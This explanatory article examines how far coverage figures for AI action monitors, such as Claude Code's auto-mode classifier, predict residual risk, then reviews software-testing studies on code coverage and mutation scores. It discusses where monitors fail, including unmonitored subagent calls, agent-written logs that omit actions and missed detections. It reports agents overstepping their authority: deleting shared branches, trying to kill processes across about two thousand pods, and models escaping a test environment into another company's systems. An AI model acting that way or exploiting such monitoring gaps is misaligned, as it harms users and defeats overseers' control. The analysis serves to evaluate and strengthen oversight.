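# What coverage metrics for AI action monitors predict about safety

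## What action monitors are and what their coverage figures count

An action monitor is a program that examines what an AI agent does and can flag or block individual steps. An agent is an AI model that carries out a task by taking actions through software tools, such as running commands, editing files, and sending requests to other computers. Companies that run agents on their own systems cannot have a person watch every step, so they leave much of the watching to monitors, which are often AI models themselves. When companies report how much they monitor, they usually give a coverage figure, the share of activity that the monitors examine. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI has reported that less than 0.1% of its traffic goes unmonitored.

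Whether near-complete coverage like that means little harm can get through depends on what the company counted and on several factors that coverage doesn't measure.

### One session of a coding agent

Programmers use branches, parallel versions of a project's code, to try changes without disturbing the rest. Some branches are on a programmer's own machine, and others are on a server the whole team shares. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a case adapted from the AI company's internal incident log, in which a user asked the coding agent Claude Code to "clean up old branches". The agent listed the branches on the shared server, built a pattern to match the old ones and issued a command to delete every match. The user may have meant only the local branches, but the agent interpreted the request more broadly, without malice.

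An action is one step by which an agent affects or reads something outside itself. An agent that lists branches and then deletes them has taken two actions. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) counts tool calls, external requests, file operations, database queries, approvals and delegation to other agents as actions. It leaves out the model's internal states between steps.

In Claude Code's auto mode, a monitor checks the command before it runs. The monitor is a second model, called the classifier, that reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic withholds the agent's own commentary to keep the agent from talking the classifier into a bad decision. Anthropic designed the classifier to block actions like the deletion in this session, which was irreversible and followed a vague request. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives a refusal and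 an instruction to find a safer way. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, the software stops the agent and turns to a human.

When review happens afterwards, the deletion runs and the monitor reads the record of the session minutes or days later. A flag can then only start a repair, in which someone restores the branches if a copy survives. That is often good enough for deleted code, but not for a confidential file on a public website, since nobody can make the people who downloaded it give it back. The advantage of reviewing later is that the agent never waits for a verdict. Charnock and colleagues note that monitoring is often delayed in this way.

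### Three uses of one word

Coverage is the number of things examined divided by the number in some stated whole, the denominator. In *Agent-Safety Evaluations as Load-Bearing Evidence*, Solozobov (2026) defines it strictly for monitors, as the share of turns in which an agent used a risky tool and an identified monitor actually scored the turn, out of all turns in which the agent used a risky tool. In one invented payment run, the monitor scores all three risky turns, so coverage is 1.0. In a second, it scores one of three, skipping a transfer and the deletion of a record, so coverage is 0.333. Solozobov warns that coverage is "NOT whether the monitor's judgment was correct".

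The choice of denominator can greatly change a coverage figure. In auto mode, file reads, searches and edits inside the project run without a call to the classifier. Suppose the branch session had contained 36 reads and edits and four shell commands. The classifier would have examined only the shell commands, which are 10% of all actions and 100% of the actions that the rules send to it. A company could honestly publish either number.

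In software testing, where the term was in use long before there were AI agents to monitor, coverage measures how much of a program a set of tests has exercised. *Statement coverage*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines the simplest kind as the percentage of the program's statements that the tests exercise. Testers compute it from runs that they set up themselves, whereas monitor coverage describes a system in use, where the agent and its users determine what happens.

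Security teams use "coverage" in yet another way. They start from a list of known dangers, commonly ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques maintained by the non-profit MITRE, and count the entries for which they have a detection rule. This number describes the set of rules and doesn't depend on any events having occurred. It can also overstate how much the rules detect. *Beyond the Heatmap* (Feffer, 2026) gives the example of a technique that attackers can carry out in eight ways, of which a team's rules detect two. The usual chart may still show the technique in green as covered.

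Coverage figures for action monitors come in four kinds:

- Count-based coverage is the share of actions, sessions or traffic examined, with each unit counting equally, so that listing the branches weighs as much as deleting them.
- Path-based coverage is the share of routes to an effect, or of sequences of actions, that the monitor examines; an agent might delete a branch through a shell command or through a request to the server, and these are two routes.
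- Risk-weighted coverage is the share examined when each action counts in proportion to the harm expected from it.
- Catalogue coverage is the security teams' number, the share of a list of known dangers for which a test or detection rule exists.

### The risk that remains

What the operator of an agent wants to know is how much harm to expect with the monitor in place. The standard term is residual risk, which NIST's *residual risk* defines as the "portion of risk remaining after security measures have been applied". For action monitors a simple formula captures it. Sort the agent's possible actions into classes, such as deletions on shared servers, messages to outsiders and edits to local files, and add up what gets through in each:

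R = Σᵢ Hᵢ (1 − cᵢ dᵢ rᵢ)

R is the residual risk, and the sign Σᵢ means a sum over all the classes, with i standing for each class in turn. The other symbols are these:

- Hᵢ is the harm to expect from class i over some period if there were no monitoring at all: the expected number of harmful actions times the average damage of one.
- cᵢ is the chance that the monitor examines a harmful action of that class.
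- dᵢ is the detection rate, the chance that the monitor flags such an action once it examines it.
- rᵢ is the chance that a flag leads to a response in time to prevent the harm.

The three chances multiply because monitoring averts harm only if all three steps succeed, one after another. Their product is the share of harm averted, and one minus the product is the share that remains. If each chance is 0.9, the product is 0.729 and about 27% of the harm remains. Charnock and colleagues divide the assessment of a monitoring system in almost the same way, into coverage, accuracy, and escalation and review.

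The formula assumes that a timely response prevents all of the harm and a late one prevents none. It also treats Hᵢ as fixed, although an agent may behave differently after a refusal, and it ignores the downsides of false alarms. These simplifications don't affect its main use here, which is to show where coverage enters the calculation and how little can be concluded from coverage alone.

If a monitor examines every action and flags none, every cᵢ equals 1, so the organization can truthfully report 100% coverage by any count. But every dᵢ equals 0, so each bracket equals 1 and R is the sum of all the Hᵢ, which is exactly the risk with no monitor installed.

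People reviewing permission prompts can have every dangerous command put in front of them and still approve most of them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers were asked to approve commands during coding sessions. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught it 13.6% of the time, while the automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Coverage of the dangerous commands was 100% in both cases, since every tester had the prompt on screen. If a refusal always prevents the harm (r = 1), human review leaves 86.4% of the harm in place and the classifier leaves 11%.

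The gap probably overstates how careless programmers are, because the testers had no project of their own to lose and Anthropic was testing its own product. More important for the formula, the same study found that testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. So c and d are not independent for human reviewers, because asking people to examine more actions can lower the rate at which they catch the bad ones. An organization that raises its coverage this way could increase its residual risk.

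Coverage sets a lower limit on the remaining risk, R. Since neither d nor r can exceed 1, R can't fall below the sum of Hᵢ(1 − cᵢ), the expected harm from actions the monitor doesn't examine. If those actions account for half of the expected harm, at least half of it remains, however good the monitor is. But coverage alone doesn't keep R below the full unmonitored risk. Low coverage of the dangerous actions therefore means that much of the risk remains, while high coverage means the risk is low only if d and r are also high.

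### Four premises between coverage and safety

The step from "coverage is high" to "residual risk is low" needs four premises:

1. The denominator is complete: it includes every action that could do harm.
2. The actions left out are no more dangerous than the actions examined.
3. The monitor flags the harmful actions that it examines.
4. Flags bring a timely response.

If all four premises hold without exception, a monitor with 99% coverage leaves at most about 1% of the harm that would occur without it. Even that may be a lot if the harm without monitoring is large enough. In practice, each premise holds to some degree and needs its own evidence.

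It is hard to establish that an agent's log is complete from the log alone. If the log supplies the denominator, an unrecorded action is missing from both the numerator and the denominator, so coverage stays at 100%. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives a short proof of the problem. Two possible histories can have identical logs even if the agent did only what was recorded in one and also did something forbidden in the other. Any rule that reads only the log must return the same verdict on both, so it can never soundly certify that every action complied. Signing the log does not help, because a signature protects only the entries that exist. Zhao reports an experiment in which a tamper-evident log kept by the software that ran the agent exposed none of 28 planted omissions and fabrications, while a log kept outside that software exposed all 28.

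The remedy is a second record that the agent does not write. In Zhao's teaching example, a firm's mail gateway shows four outgoing emails with attachments, while the agent's properly signed log shows three. Records can also go missing by accident. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Charnock and colleagues report that when the research groups METR and Redwood Research investigated, an estimated 10% of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts because software containers had reset or runs had ended early.

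Whether the second premise holds depends on why the unexamined actions went unexamined. Auto mode skips edits inside the project because the user can inspect and reverse them through version control, the system that keeps a project's earlier states. That is a reason to think the skipped actions are less harmful than the rest, so the premise looks safe in this case. An unintended gap gives no such reason. When METR spent three weeks testing Anthropic's internal monitoring in March 2026, it found that the monitoring entirely missed calls made by subagents, the helper agents that do part of a main agent's work. Nothing suggests that delegating work makes it less harmful. A published figure usually averages coverage over the number of actions, while R in the formula depends on coverage weighted by Hᵢ, and the two averages can differ greatly.

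Some measurements bear on the third premise. Anthropic tested the auto mode classifier on 52 real cases in which Claude Code had gone beyond what its user authorized, and the classifier let 17% through. In most of the misses that the company examined, the classifier had correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as authorized. For example, when a user said to clean up a proposed code change, it treated that as consent to overwrite the change's history. The sample is small and contains only actions that an employee refused or that someone flagged later. It omits harmful actions that nobody noticed, so the true miss rate could well be higher.

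Some of those misses result from keeping false alarms low enough for the tool to be usable. The classifier's fast first stage alone missed only 6.6% of the 52 cases, but it also blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions. A slower second stage re-examines whatever the first one flags, which cuts false alarms to 0.4% but raises misses to 17%. Coverage is the same with or without the second stage. The detection rate also depends on the information the monitor receives. Nian and colleagues describe a log that records a database call without the query or the data returned. The action counts as covered, but a monitor that reads only this log can't distinguish a routine lookup from a theft.

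The last premise holds almost automatically when the monitor blocks actions. In one incident Anthropic reports, Claude attempted to kill processes across roughly two thousand pods (groups of running programs) and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs on hundreds of processors. The classifier flagged the commands before they ran, so the flag itself was the response. If the same classifier had read the session an hour later, c and d would have been just as high, but r would have been close to zero. Charnock and colleagues point out that delayed review can also fail because later filters can discard a session that an earlier stage flagged, so no reviewer receives it. They add that Anthropic has said it has not extensively evaluated the summarizing and human-review stages of its own monitoring. Estimates of r for those stages are therefore mostly guesses at present.

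## Whether code coverage predicts how many faults a test suite finds

Software testers have reported coverage for decades, and they can check whether it predicts how many faults their tests find, which people who monitor agents can rarely do for their own coverage figures. Testers put known faults into a program, run the tests and count how many they find. If test suites with higher coverage find more faults, coverage is some evidence about the faults that remain. Researchers who have run this experiment disagree about the result, partly because they compared different things.

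### Three kinds of coverage on five lines

A test runs a program on chosen inputs and checks the result. Take a program that works out a delivery fee from a parcel's weight in kilograms and the type of delivery:

```
1  fee = 0
2  if weight > 20:
3      fee = 5
4  if express:
5      fee = fee + 10
```

Statement coverage, the simplest kind, reaches 100% with a single test: a 30-kilogram express parcel makes the program execute all five lines.

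Branch coverage, sometimes called decision coverage, is the percentage of possible decision outcomes that the tests produce. The program's two `if`s can each turn out true or false, which makes four outcomes. The heavy express parcel produces only the two true ones, so branch coverage is 50%. A second test, with a 10-kilogram ordinary parcel, produces the two false outcomes and brings coverage to 100%.

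Path coverage is the share of possible paths through the program, from start to finish, that the tests follow. This program has four, since a parcel can be heavy or light and express or ordinary. The two tests follow two of them, so path coverage is 50%, and reaching 100% takes four tests. Each further independent `if` doubles the number of paths, so a program with ten has 1,024. Because the number grows this fast and a loop can make it unlimited, tools that measure path coverage have to simplify.

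Full path coverage guarantees full branch coverage, which guarantees full statement coverage. Testers therefore call path coverage the strongest of the three criteria. This ranking suggests, but does not show, that path coverage best predicts how many faults a suite finds.

### Scoring tests with planted faults

Researchers usually can't score a test suite by the share of a program's faults it detects, because they don't know what all the faults are (Just, Jalali and colleagues, 2014, *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*). They mostly use mutants instead, which are copies of the program that each have a small fault inserted. A tool makes thousands of mutants by altering constants, negating conditions or deleting statements, then runs the whole suite on each one. A mutant is "killed" if at least one test fails, and the suite's mutation score is the share of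 mutants it kills.

Suppose the fee program has four tests, one for each path, using weights of 30 and 10 kilograms. One mutant replaces the plus sign in line 5 with a minus, and both express tests fail on it. Another lacks line 3, and both tests with heavy parcels fail on it. A third has `weight >= 20` in line 2. It survives because it differs from the original only for a parcel of exactly 20 kilograms, which no test includes. The suite kills two of the three mutants despite having 100% coverage by all three criteria, because executing a faulty line reveals the fault only when the input produces a wrong result and the test checks that result.

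Some mutants can't be killed because they behave exactly like the original program. Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, give the example of a loop that counts up by one and stops when the counter equals 10. Changing the condition to "10 or more" has no effect on what the program does. Researchers leave such equivalent mutants out of the denominator, but no algorithm can recognize all of them, and checking thousands by hand is slow. Large studies therefore usually assume that any mutant the developers' complete suite fails to kill is equivalent, which also excludes some faults that the developers missed.

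### Thirty-one thousand random suites

Larger test suites tend to have higher coverage and to find more faults. If size alone explained both, coverage would predict the number of faults found no better than a count of the tests. Inozemtseva and Holmes designed their study to separate the effect of coverage from the effect of size.

Inozemtseva and Holmes took five open-source Java programs of between 80,000 and 724,000 lines, among them a database, a charting library and a compiler. Each program's developers had written between 628 and 7,947 tests. From these tests, Inozemtseva and Holmes drew 31,000 random suites, with 1,000 suites per program at each fixed size of 3 tests, 10, 30 and so on, up to 3,000 where the program had enough. For each suite they measured statement coverage, decision coverage and the more demanding modified condition coverage, which requires tests for every combination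 of the elementary conditions inside a decision.

They scored each suite in two ways. The raw score is the share of all non-equivalent mutants that the suite kills. The normalized score is the share it kills of the mutants whose altered line it executes. Suppose suite A covers 50% of the mutants and kills 80% of those, while suite B covers 60% and kills 70% of those. B has the higher raw score, 0.42 against 0.40, but A more thoroughly tests the code it reaches.

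The raw score is the share of mutants covered multiplied by the share of covered mutants killed. These shares correspond to c and d in the formula for residual risk, with mutants in place of harmful actions. Coverage is bound to correlate somewhat with the raw score because it is nearly the same as the first share. The normalized score corresponds to d alone, so it is a more direct test of whether a suite that covers more also detects a larger share of what it covers.

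Inozemtseva and Holmes measured the agreement between coverage and score with Kendall's τ, which compares every pair of suites. If there are no ties, τ is the share of pairs in which the suite with higher coverage also has the higher score, minus the share in which it has the lower score. A value of 1 means that coverage ranks the suites in the same order as their scores, and 0 means that coverage doesn't help to rank them.

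Without controlling for suite size, τ between coverage and the raw score was high in every program, from 0.79 to 0.95. With the normalized score, it ranged from 0.50 to 0.84 in four programs and was −0.35 in the fifth, the database HSQLDB. HSQLDB's higher-coverage suites contained tests that ran a lot of code but killed few of the mutants in it.

Comparing only suites of the same size always lowered the correlations, which were then generally moderate for the raw score and low for the normalized one. The results varied widely between programs. In Joda Time, a date-handling library, τ dropped from at least 0.80 to roughly zero. In Apache POI, which reads and writes Microsoft documents, τ for the raw score dropped from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85, depending on suite size. A correlation in that range is still useful.

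The stronger criteria added little. Across all the suites, τ between any two of the three coverage measures was at least 0.91, so they ranked the suites in almost the same order and had almost the same relation to mutants killed. The US Federal Aviation Administration's standard for the most critical aircraft software requires full coverage by a close relative of modified condition coverage. Inozemtseva and Holmes suggest that this requirement may raise costs without necessarily raising quality. That goes somewhat further than their data, since their random suites rarely reached very high coverage, and several older studies had found that fault detection rises steeply only near the top of the range. They acknowledge this gap but reply that a relationship that appears only above 90% coverage is of no use to most developers, who never reach that level.

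### One suite per project

*Code Coverage for Suite Evaluation by Developers* (Gopinath, Jensen and Groce, 2014) starts from the observation that developers usually have one test suite, rather than many to choose from, and want to know whether it is good enough. It was presented at the same conference as Inozemtseva and Holmes's paper and reached a much more favourable conclusion about coverage.

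Gopinath and colleagues began with 1,254 Java projects from GitHub, of which 729 had any tests. After they dropped projects that would not build, failed their own tests or ran for over an hour, 232 remained for which they had both statement coverage and a mutation score. Each project contributed one data point, from its developers' unmodified test suite. The researchers measured how well coverage predicted mutation score across projects, then repeated the analysis with suites written by Randoop, an automatic test generator.

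| Kind of coverage | R², developers' suites | τ, developers' suites | R², generated suites | τ, generated suites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| Block | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.48 |
| Branch | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.52 |
| Path | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.49 |

R² is the share of the variation in mutation scores that the fitted line accounts for. A block is a run of statements that always execute together. Statement coverage, the weakest criterion in theory, had the best result in every column. On its fitted line, the mutation score is about 0.87 times the statement coverage. Neither project size nor code complexity improved the prediction.

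The R² of 0.94 overstates how well coverage separates one decent suite from another. Gopinath and colleagues forced the line through zero because a suite that executes no code kills no mutants. Statistical software normally computes R² for such a line by measuring variation from zero instead of from the average, which makes the fit look better. Among the 41 projects with at least 80% statement coverage, R² was slightly higher, at 0.95, but τ was 0.46, down from 0.82 for the whole sample. If ties are ignored, this means coverage ranked about 91% of pairs of projects correctly in the whole sample but only about 73% among the well-tested ones, compared with 50% for guessing.

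Gopinath and colleagues also give a mundane explanation for why statement coverage predicted mutation scores best. Mutation tools plant faults in statements, and the number of mutants in a project rises almost exactly with the number of statements (R² = 0.96). If one branch of a decision contains ten statements and the other contains one, branch coverage counts the two equally, but most of the mutants are in the longer branch. Statement coverage predicts the mutation score well because mutants are spread evenly over statements. Real faults are less evenly spread. Inozemtseva and Holmes cite evidence that most faults in object-oriented systems, the kind usually written in Java, are in a few components.

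The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Coverage ranges from almost none to almost complete across projects, and the mutation score rises with it. Coverage varies much less among random test suites of equal size for a single program, and small differences in coverage predict the mutation score poorly.

### The dispute over suite size

Six years later, Gopinath and Holmes, who had been on opposite sides of this disagreement, tried to settle it in a paper with six other researchers. In *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size* (Chen, Gopinath and colleagues, 2020), they argue that researchers should not hold test set size fixed.

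An invented example shows how combining test suites of different sizes can strengthen the correlation between coverage and faults found. Three suites of 10 tests cover 40%, 41% and 42% of a program and kill 31, 30 and 32 of its 100 mutants, respectively. Three suites of 100 tests cover 70%, 71% and 72% and kill 61, 60 and 62. Across all six suites, the suite with higher coverage kills more mutants in 13 of the 15 pairs, so Kendall's τ is (13 − 2)/15, or 0.73. Among the three suites of either size, it does so in two of the three pairs, and τ is 0.33.

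Size may have been a confounder, a third factor that raises both coverage and fault detection and makes them look more closely related than they are. If so, the drop from 0.73 to 0.33 corrects an overestimate. But suppose that the developers added the 90 extra tests because the old ones reached only 40% of the code. Then trying to raise coverage made the suite larger, and the larger suite found more faults. A researcher who compares only suites of equal size leaves out the rise in coverage from about 41% to about 71%, which is what helped find those faults, and tests only whether a difference of one or two points matters. Chen and colleagues stress that both explanations produce the same correlations, so nobody can tell from a drop in τ which is true. They favour an explanation closer to the second, because developers don't aim for a certain number of tests. The number also means little,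 since a programmer can merge ten tests into one or split one into ten without changing what gets checked.

Chen and colleagues also object to the statistics of studies with a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a suite finds one particular fault. The ordinary (Pearson) correlation between coverage and success can change with the difficulty of the fault, even when coverage completely determines the outcome. For example, if ten suites have coverage of 51%, 52% and so on up to 60%, and only the five with the highest coverage find the fault, the correlation is 0.87. If the fault is easier and only the suite with 51% misses it, the correlation falls to 0.52, although every suite that finds the fault still has higher coverage than the one that misses it. If all ten find it, the correlation is undefined because the outcome doesn't vary.

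This happens with real faults, such as Closure-100 in Defects4J, a public collection of bugs from Java projects. Of the 6,068 available tests, 23 expose the fault. A random suite with a tenth of the tests misses all 23 with a probability of about 0.9²³, or 0.09, so roughly 91% of such suites find it. At that success rate, the highest correlation that Chen and colleagues' formula allows is 0.56. They observed a correlation of 0.31 between the mutation score and whether a suite found the fault, which is usually called weak but is more than half of the possible maximum. For 15% of the faults they examined, suites with a tenth of the tests could not have produced a correlation above 0.1 even if the underlying relationship were perfect.

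The objection about yes-or-no outcomes hardly applies to Inozemtseva and Holmes, who used ranks and scores over thousands of mutants. It applies more strongly to later research that used the fixed-size design on single real faults. The objection about cause and effect applies to both, but it doesn't make coverage useful as a fine-grained measure. If two suites have the same number of tests and one has 71% coverage and the other 72%, there is still very little reason to prefer the second.

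Chen and colleagues then ran an experiment that controlled for suite size without fixing it in advance. For each of 231 real faults in Defects4J, they picked the developers' tests in random order, kept a test only if it raised coverage, and stopped when no remaining test could raise it further. They repeated this 100 times per fault and compared the suite at every step with a random suite of the same size. On average, the suites chosen for coverage were more likely to contain a test that exposes the fault. They were also at least as good as suites of equal size chosen to kill mutants, until coverage could rise no further. After that, adding tests that killed more mutants kept improving the suite, and the best strategy overall was to add tests for coverage first and then to kill mutants.

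The same paper also has a less encouraging result. Chen and colleagues took suites that detected a fault and removed tests while keeping coverage the same. The smaller suites were substantially less likely to find the fault. When the researchers preserved the mutation score instead, most of the smaller suites still found it. So two suites with the same coverage can differ considerably in what they detect.

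### Whether mutants stand in for real faults

Most of these numbers come from experiments with mutants, which are very simple mistakes. If suites that kill many mutants were no better at finding the mistakes programmers really make, the correlations above would be weak evidence about software quality.

The best-known early evidence comes from *Using Mutation Analysis for Assessing and Comparing Testing Coverage Criteria* (Andrews, Briand and colleagues, 2006), which studied a single C program of about 5,900 lines that the European Space Agency had developed for describing arrays of antennas. The program came with 34 usable real faults, which people had found during testing and use, and a pool of 13,585 tests. Andrews and colleagues added 736 mutants and built 230 suites for each of four coverage criteria, spread evenly from 50% to 95% coverage. They then used the share of mutants each suite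 killed to predict the share of real faults it found. The average error was between 8% and 10% of the true value, and above 85% coverage the error was almost always below 15%.

With mutants validated for this program, they could also examine the effect of suite size. Both size and coverage contributed to the number of mutants killed, and suites of 100 tests built for coverage killed 13 percentage points more of the mutants than random suites of the same size. The four coverage criteria were about equally effective for a given number of tests. The more demanding ones required more tests to reach the same coverage percentage, which fits what Inozemtseva and Holmes later found.

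Andrews and colleagues also offer an explanation for why studies disagree about high coverage. When they counted all the mutants, detection rose fairly steadily with coverage. When they kept only the mutants that fewer than 1.5% of the tests could detect, detection stayed low over most of the range and rose sharply in the last 10 to 20 points. Earlier researchers who reported sharp rises near the top had excluded the easy faults. The faults left in a carefully reviewed program are mostly hard ones, so 80% coverage is less informative about such a program than about one that hasn't been reviewed.

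One program with 34 faults is weak evidence for a general rule. Just and colleagues assembled 357 real faults from five Java programs. For each fault, they had the developers' test suite from before the repair and the one from after it, which included a test that exposes the fault. They found that how well a suite detects mutants correlates with how well it detects real faults, independently of code coverage. *Can Testedness be Effectively Measured?* (Ahmed, Gopinath and colleagues, 2016) summarizes their results as showing that the fault-exposing tests raised the mutation score in 73% of cases, branch coverage in 50% and statement coverage in 30%. Statement coverage therefore did not rise in about 70% of cases, even though the developers had added a test that exposes a real fault.

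Other studies give less support for using mutants in place of real faults. According to Ahmed and colleagues, Namin and Kakarla found only a weak correlation between mutants and real faults, working partly with the same C program but using different rules for making mutants. When researchers drew test suites of fixed size for the 231 faults in Defects4J, the correlation between killing mutants and finding the real fault became weak or negligible, though Chen and colleagues attribute much of that to the limits on correlation described above. Mutants seem to be a usable substitute for real faults in broad comparisons, but not when mutation scores differ by only a few points.

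### Bugs that developers fixed later

Ahmed and colleagues avoided the question of artificial faults by looking at what happened to code after its developers tested it. If testing works and coverage measures how thorough it is, well-covered code should need fewer repairs later.

They computed statement coverage and mutation scores for every statement, block, method and class in 49 Java projects as they stood on 1 December 2014. Then they followed each piece of code forward in time and counted the changes that fixed bugs. They stopped at the first change of another kind, because the old tests may no longer apply once new functionality is added. Working at the level of individual pieces of code avoids the argument over suite size, since all of a project's code is tested by the same suite.

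Higher coverage was only very weakly associated with fewer later fixes, with linear correlations between −0.11 and −0.14 for statements, blocks and methods. The mutation score was hardly a better predictor. Whether code was covered at all predicted later fixes much better. Statements that some test executed received 0.68 later fixes on average, against 1.20 for statements that no test executed. For methods, the averages were 0.40 and 0.87.

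Statements with a mutation score of at least 75% averaged 0.58 fixes, compared with 1.16 for the rest. When Ahmed and colleagues looked only at code that some test executed, the gap narrowed to 0.58 against 0.95. It therefore seems to matter how well tests check the code's results, not only whether they run it. Thresholds of 25%, 50% and 75% separated code with fewer fixes from code with more about equally well, so the data don't support any particular target, such as the popular 80%.

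The comparison relied on a machine-learning classifier to identify bug fixes, but in validation the classifier recognized only 43% of them. This would bias the results only if the classifier missed fixes at different rates in covered and uncovered code, which seems unlikely. A more serious possibility is that good programmers write both more tests and better code. Ahmed and colleagues acknowledge that this may explain part of the gap, though they think the more likely cause is that tests expose bugs, which developers then fix. The pattern reversed for whole classes. Classes with perfect statement coverage received 0.90 fixes per statement, compared with 0.24 for other classes, and Ahmed and colleagues have no good explanation. Perhaps developers write the most tests for classes they already know to be troublesome.

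Ahmed and colleagues cite a study by Mockus, Nagappan and Dinh-Trong (2009), which also found that higher coverage went with fewer defects after release, and that reaching higher coverage took more testing effort. Neither study is an experiment, because coverage wasn't assigned at random. But both count faults that people met in use or thought worth repairing, which are closer to what coverage is supposed to predict than deleted statements are.

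### Coverage of the request instead of the code

All the measures so far assess coverage of the program itself. When an AI model writes the program from a written description, or prompt, coverage of the prompt can also be measured. *Prompt Coverage Adequacy* (Tambon, Chenouard and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring the share of the prompt's requirements that at least one test addresses.

One of their examples is a function that should average the whole numbers from n to m, round the result and convert it to binary, but return −1 if n is greater than m. If the model's code omits that last requirement, a single test with ordinary inputs executes every statement and passes. Statement coverage is then 100%, and no coverage tool can flag the missing check, because these tools only mark code that exists. A list of requirements would show that no test checks the case where n is greater than m.

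Deciding automatically which test belongs to which requirement is harder. Tambon and colleagues split the prompt into requirement sentences, ask a language model whether a given test is consistent with the prompt, and record the probability it assigns to answering yes. Then they repeat the question while increasing the weight that the model's attention mechanism gives to one requirement. If the probability of a yes rises by more than a set margin, they count that requirement as covered by that test. Prompt coverage is the fraction of requirements covered by at least one test.

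The experiment used two collections of Python problems, 164 from HumanEval+ and 112 from LiveCodeBench, with ten AI-written solutions to each problem, some of them faulty. The statistical model controlled for the number of tests. With suites of three tests on HumanEval+, going from no prompt coverage to full coverage raised the chance of detecting a fault by 39 percentage points when Qwen2.5-Coder computed the coverage, and by 15 when Gemma3 did. On LiveCodeBench the gains were 7 and 9 points, respectively. In all cases the benefit shrank as the suites grew. The gap between 39 and 15 points on the same problems suggests that prompt coverage depends a good deal on which model computes it, unlike a count of executed lines.

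In a second experiment, Tambon and colleagues took 88 faulty programs from HumanEval+ and 68 from LiveCodeBench whose faults the existing tests had missed. They asked another model, GPT-4.1-nano, to write more tests. In one condition, it received the faulty code with the unexecuted lines marked, and in the other, the prompt with the uncovered requirements marked. A fault counted as detected if a new test failed on the faulty program and passed on correct ones.

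| Guidance for the new tests | HumanEval+ faults detected | LiveCodeBench faults detected |
|---|---|---|
| Unexecuted lines marked in the code | 16 of 88 (18.2%) | 16 of 68 (23.5%) |
| Uncovered requirements marked in the prompt | 43 of 88 (48.9%) | 39 of 68 (57.4%) |

The difference is large, but it isn't clear how much of it is due to the coverage measure, because the test-writing model was also given different material in the two conditions. On HumanEval+, the tests guided by code coverage made 54 of the 88 faulty programs behave differently from a correct one, yet detected only 16 of the faults, probably because the model read the faulty code and recorded the code's wrong outputs as the expected ones. A third condition, with the prompt but no marks on it, would have shown what the marks themselves contribute. The programs are also short exercises, whereas Inozemtseva and Holmes studied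 systems of up to 724,000 lines. Still, the tests guided by code coverage found nine faults across the two collections that the other tests missed.

Even so, the result qualifies the finding that stronger criteria add little. Statement, decision and modified condition coverage all count parts of the same code, and they rise and fall together. None of them shows when the code omits a requirement. Measuring coverage of a different set of items, such as requirements, can add information that a stricter measure of code coverage can't.

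### Low figures and high figures

Low coverage is better evidence that a test suite misses faults than high coverage is that it finds them. A test can't expose a fault in a line it never runs, so low coverage identifies parts of a program where faults would go unnoticed. This is true however the disputes about suite size and mutants are resolved. Even Inozemtseva and Holmes, the most sceptical researchers here, recommend using coverage to find under-tested code. Similarly, a monitor can't catch a harmful action it never checks, so monitor coverage gives a lower bound on residual risk.

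High coverage removes that one obstacle but doesn't show how well the tests check the code they run. It is still a better sign than low coverage, since suites built to raise coverage find more faults than random ones. However, none of these studies gives a reliable estimate of how many more real faults a manager would remove by setting a coverage target of 90% instead of 85%.

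## Why covered code can still hide faults

Executing a faulty line is only the beginning of finding the fault. Du, Palepu and Jones (2024), in *Ripples of a Mutation*, describe four steps by which a test exposes a fault:

1. Reach: the test executes the faulty code.
2. Infect: the faulty code makes the program's state wrong, for example by storing a wrong value.
3. Propagate: the error spreads to an output, or to some other place where the test can observe it.
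4. Reveal: the oracle, which is whatever decides whether a result is right or wrong, notices the error.

Coverage measures only whether the tests reach the code. If any later step fails, the test passes and the fault stays in the program.

### A fault in fully covered code

This function, adapted from an example by Du and colleagues, takes 10 dollars from a customer's wallet for a month's membership:

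```
1  def charge_one_month(account):
2      can_pay = account.wallet >= 10
3      if can_pay:
4          account.wallet = account.wallet - 10
5          account.active = True
6      if account.wallet <= 0:
7          account.active = False
8      return can_pay
```

Line 6 should use `< 0`, so that only customers with a negative balance lose their membership. As written, it also cancels the membership of anyone whose payment leaves a balance of exactly zero.

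A test that starts with 25 dollars reaches line 6 with a balance of 15, where the faulty comparison gives the same result as the correct one, so the state isn't infected. A test that starts with 10 dollars leaves a balance of zero, and line 7 wrongly cancels the membership. The wrong value is still in the account when the function finishes, so it has propagated to where the test can read it. If a later routine had recalculated the membership before the test read it, the error would have disappeared. Ayad, AlBlwi and Mili call such an error masked in *Detecting Faults vs. Revealing Failures*.

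The test in the original example checks that the function returned true and that the wallet is empty. Both results are correct, so the test passes. It executes all seven lines of the function's body, so statement coverage is 100%, and it would be 100% even if the test checked nothing. A check on `active` would have revealed the fault.

That check is easy to write because the correct membership status is obvious. Often the right result is much harder to determine, a difficulty testers call the oracle problem. Groce, Alipour and Gopinath point out in *Coverage and Its Discontents* (2014) that recognizing a crash can be trivial, while the easiest way to tell whether a file system works properly is to compare it with another that does.

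To measure how often each step fails, Du and colleagues planted 43,577 mutants in ten open-source Java projects and followed more than 1.1 million test runs that executed one. They compared the program's state with that of an unmodified run when the mutated method finished, and again at the end of the test. Depending on the project, the mutant infected the state in 64% to 94% of runs. The error reached the test code in 85% to 93% of the infected runs. In nine projects, the tests then failed in 60% to 95% of those runs, but in the tenth, jline-reader, they failed in only about 29%. Overall, between 22% and 67% of the runs that executed a mutant ended in a failed test, but coverage counts all of the runs alike.

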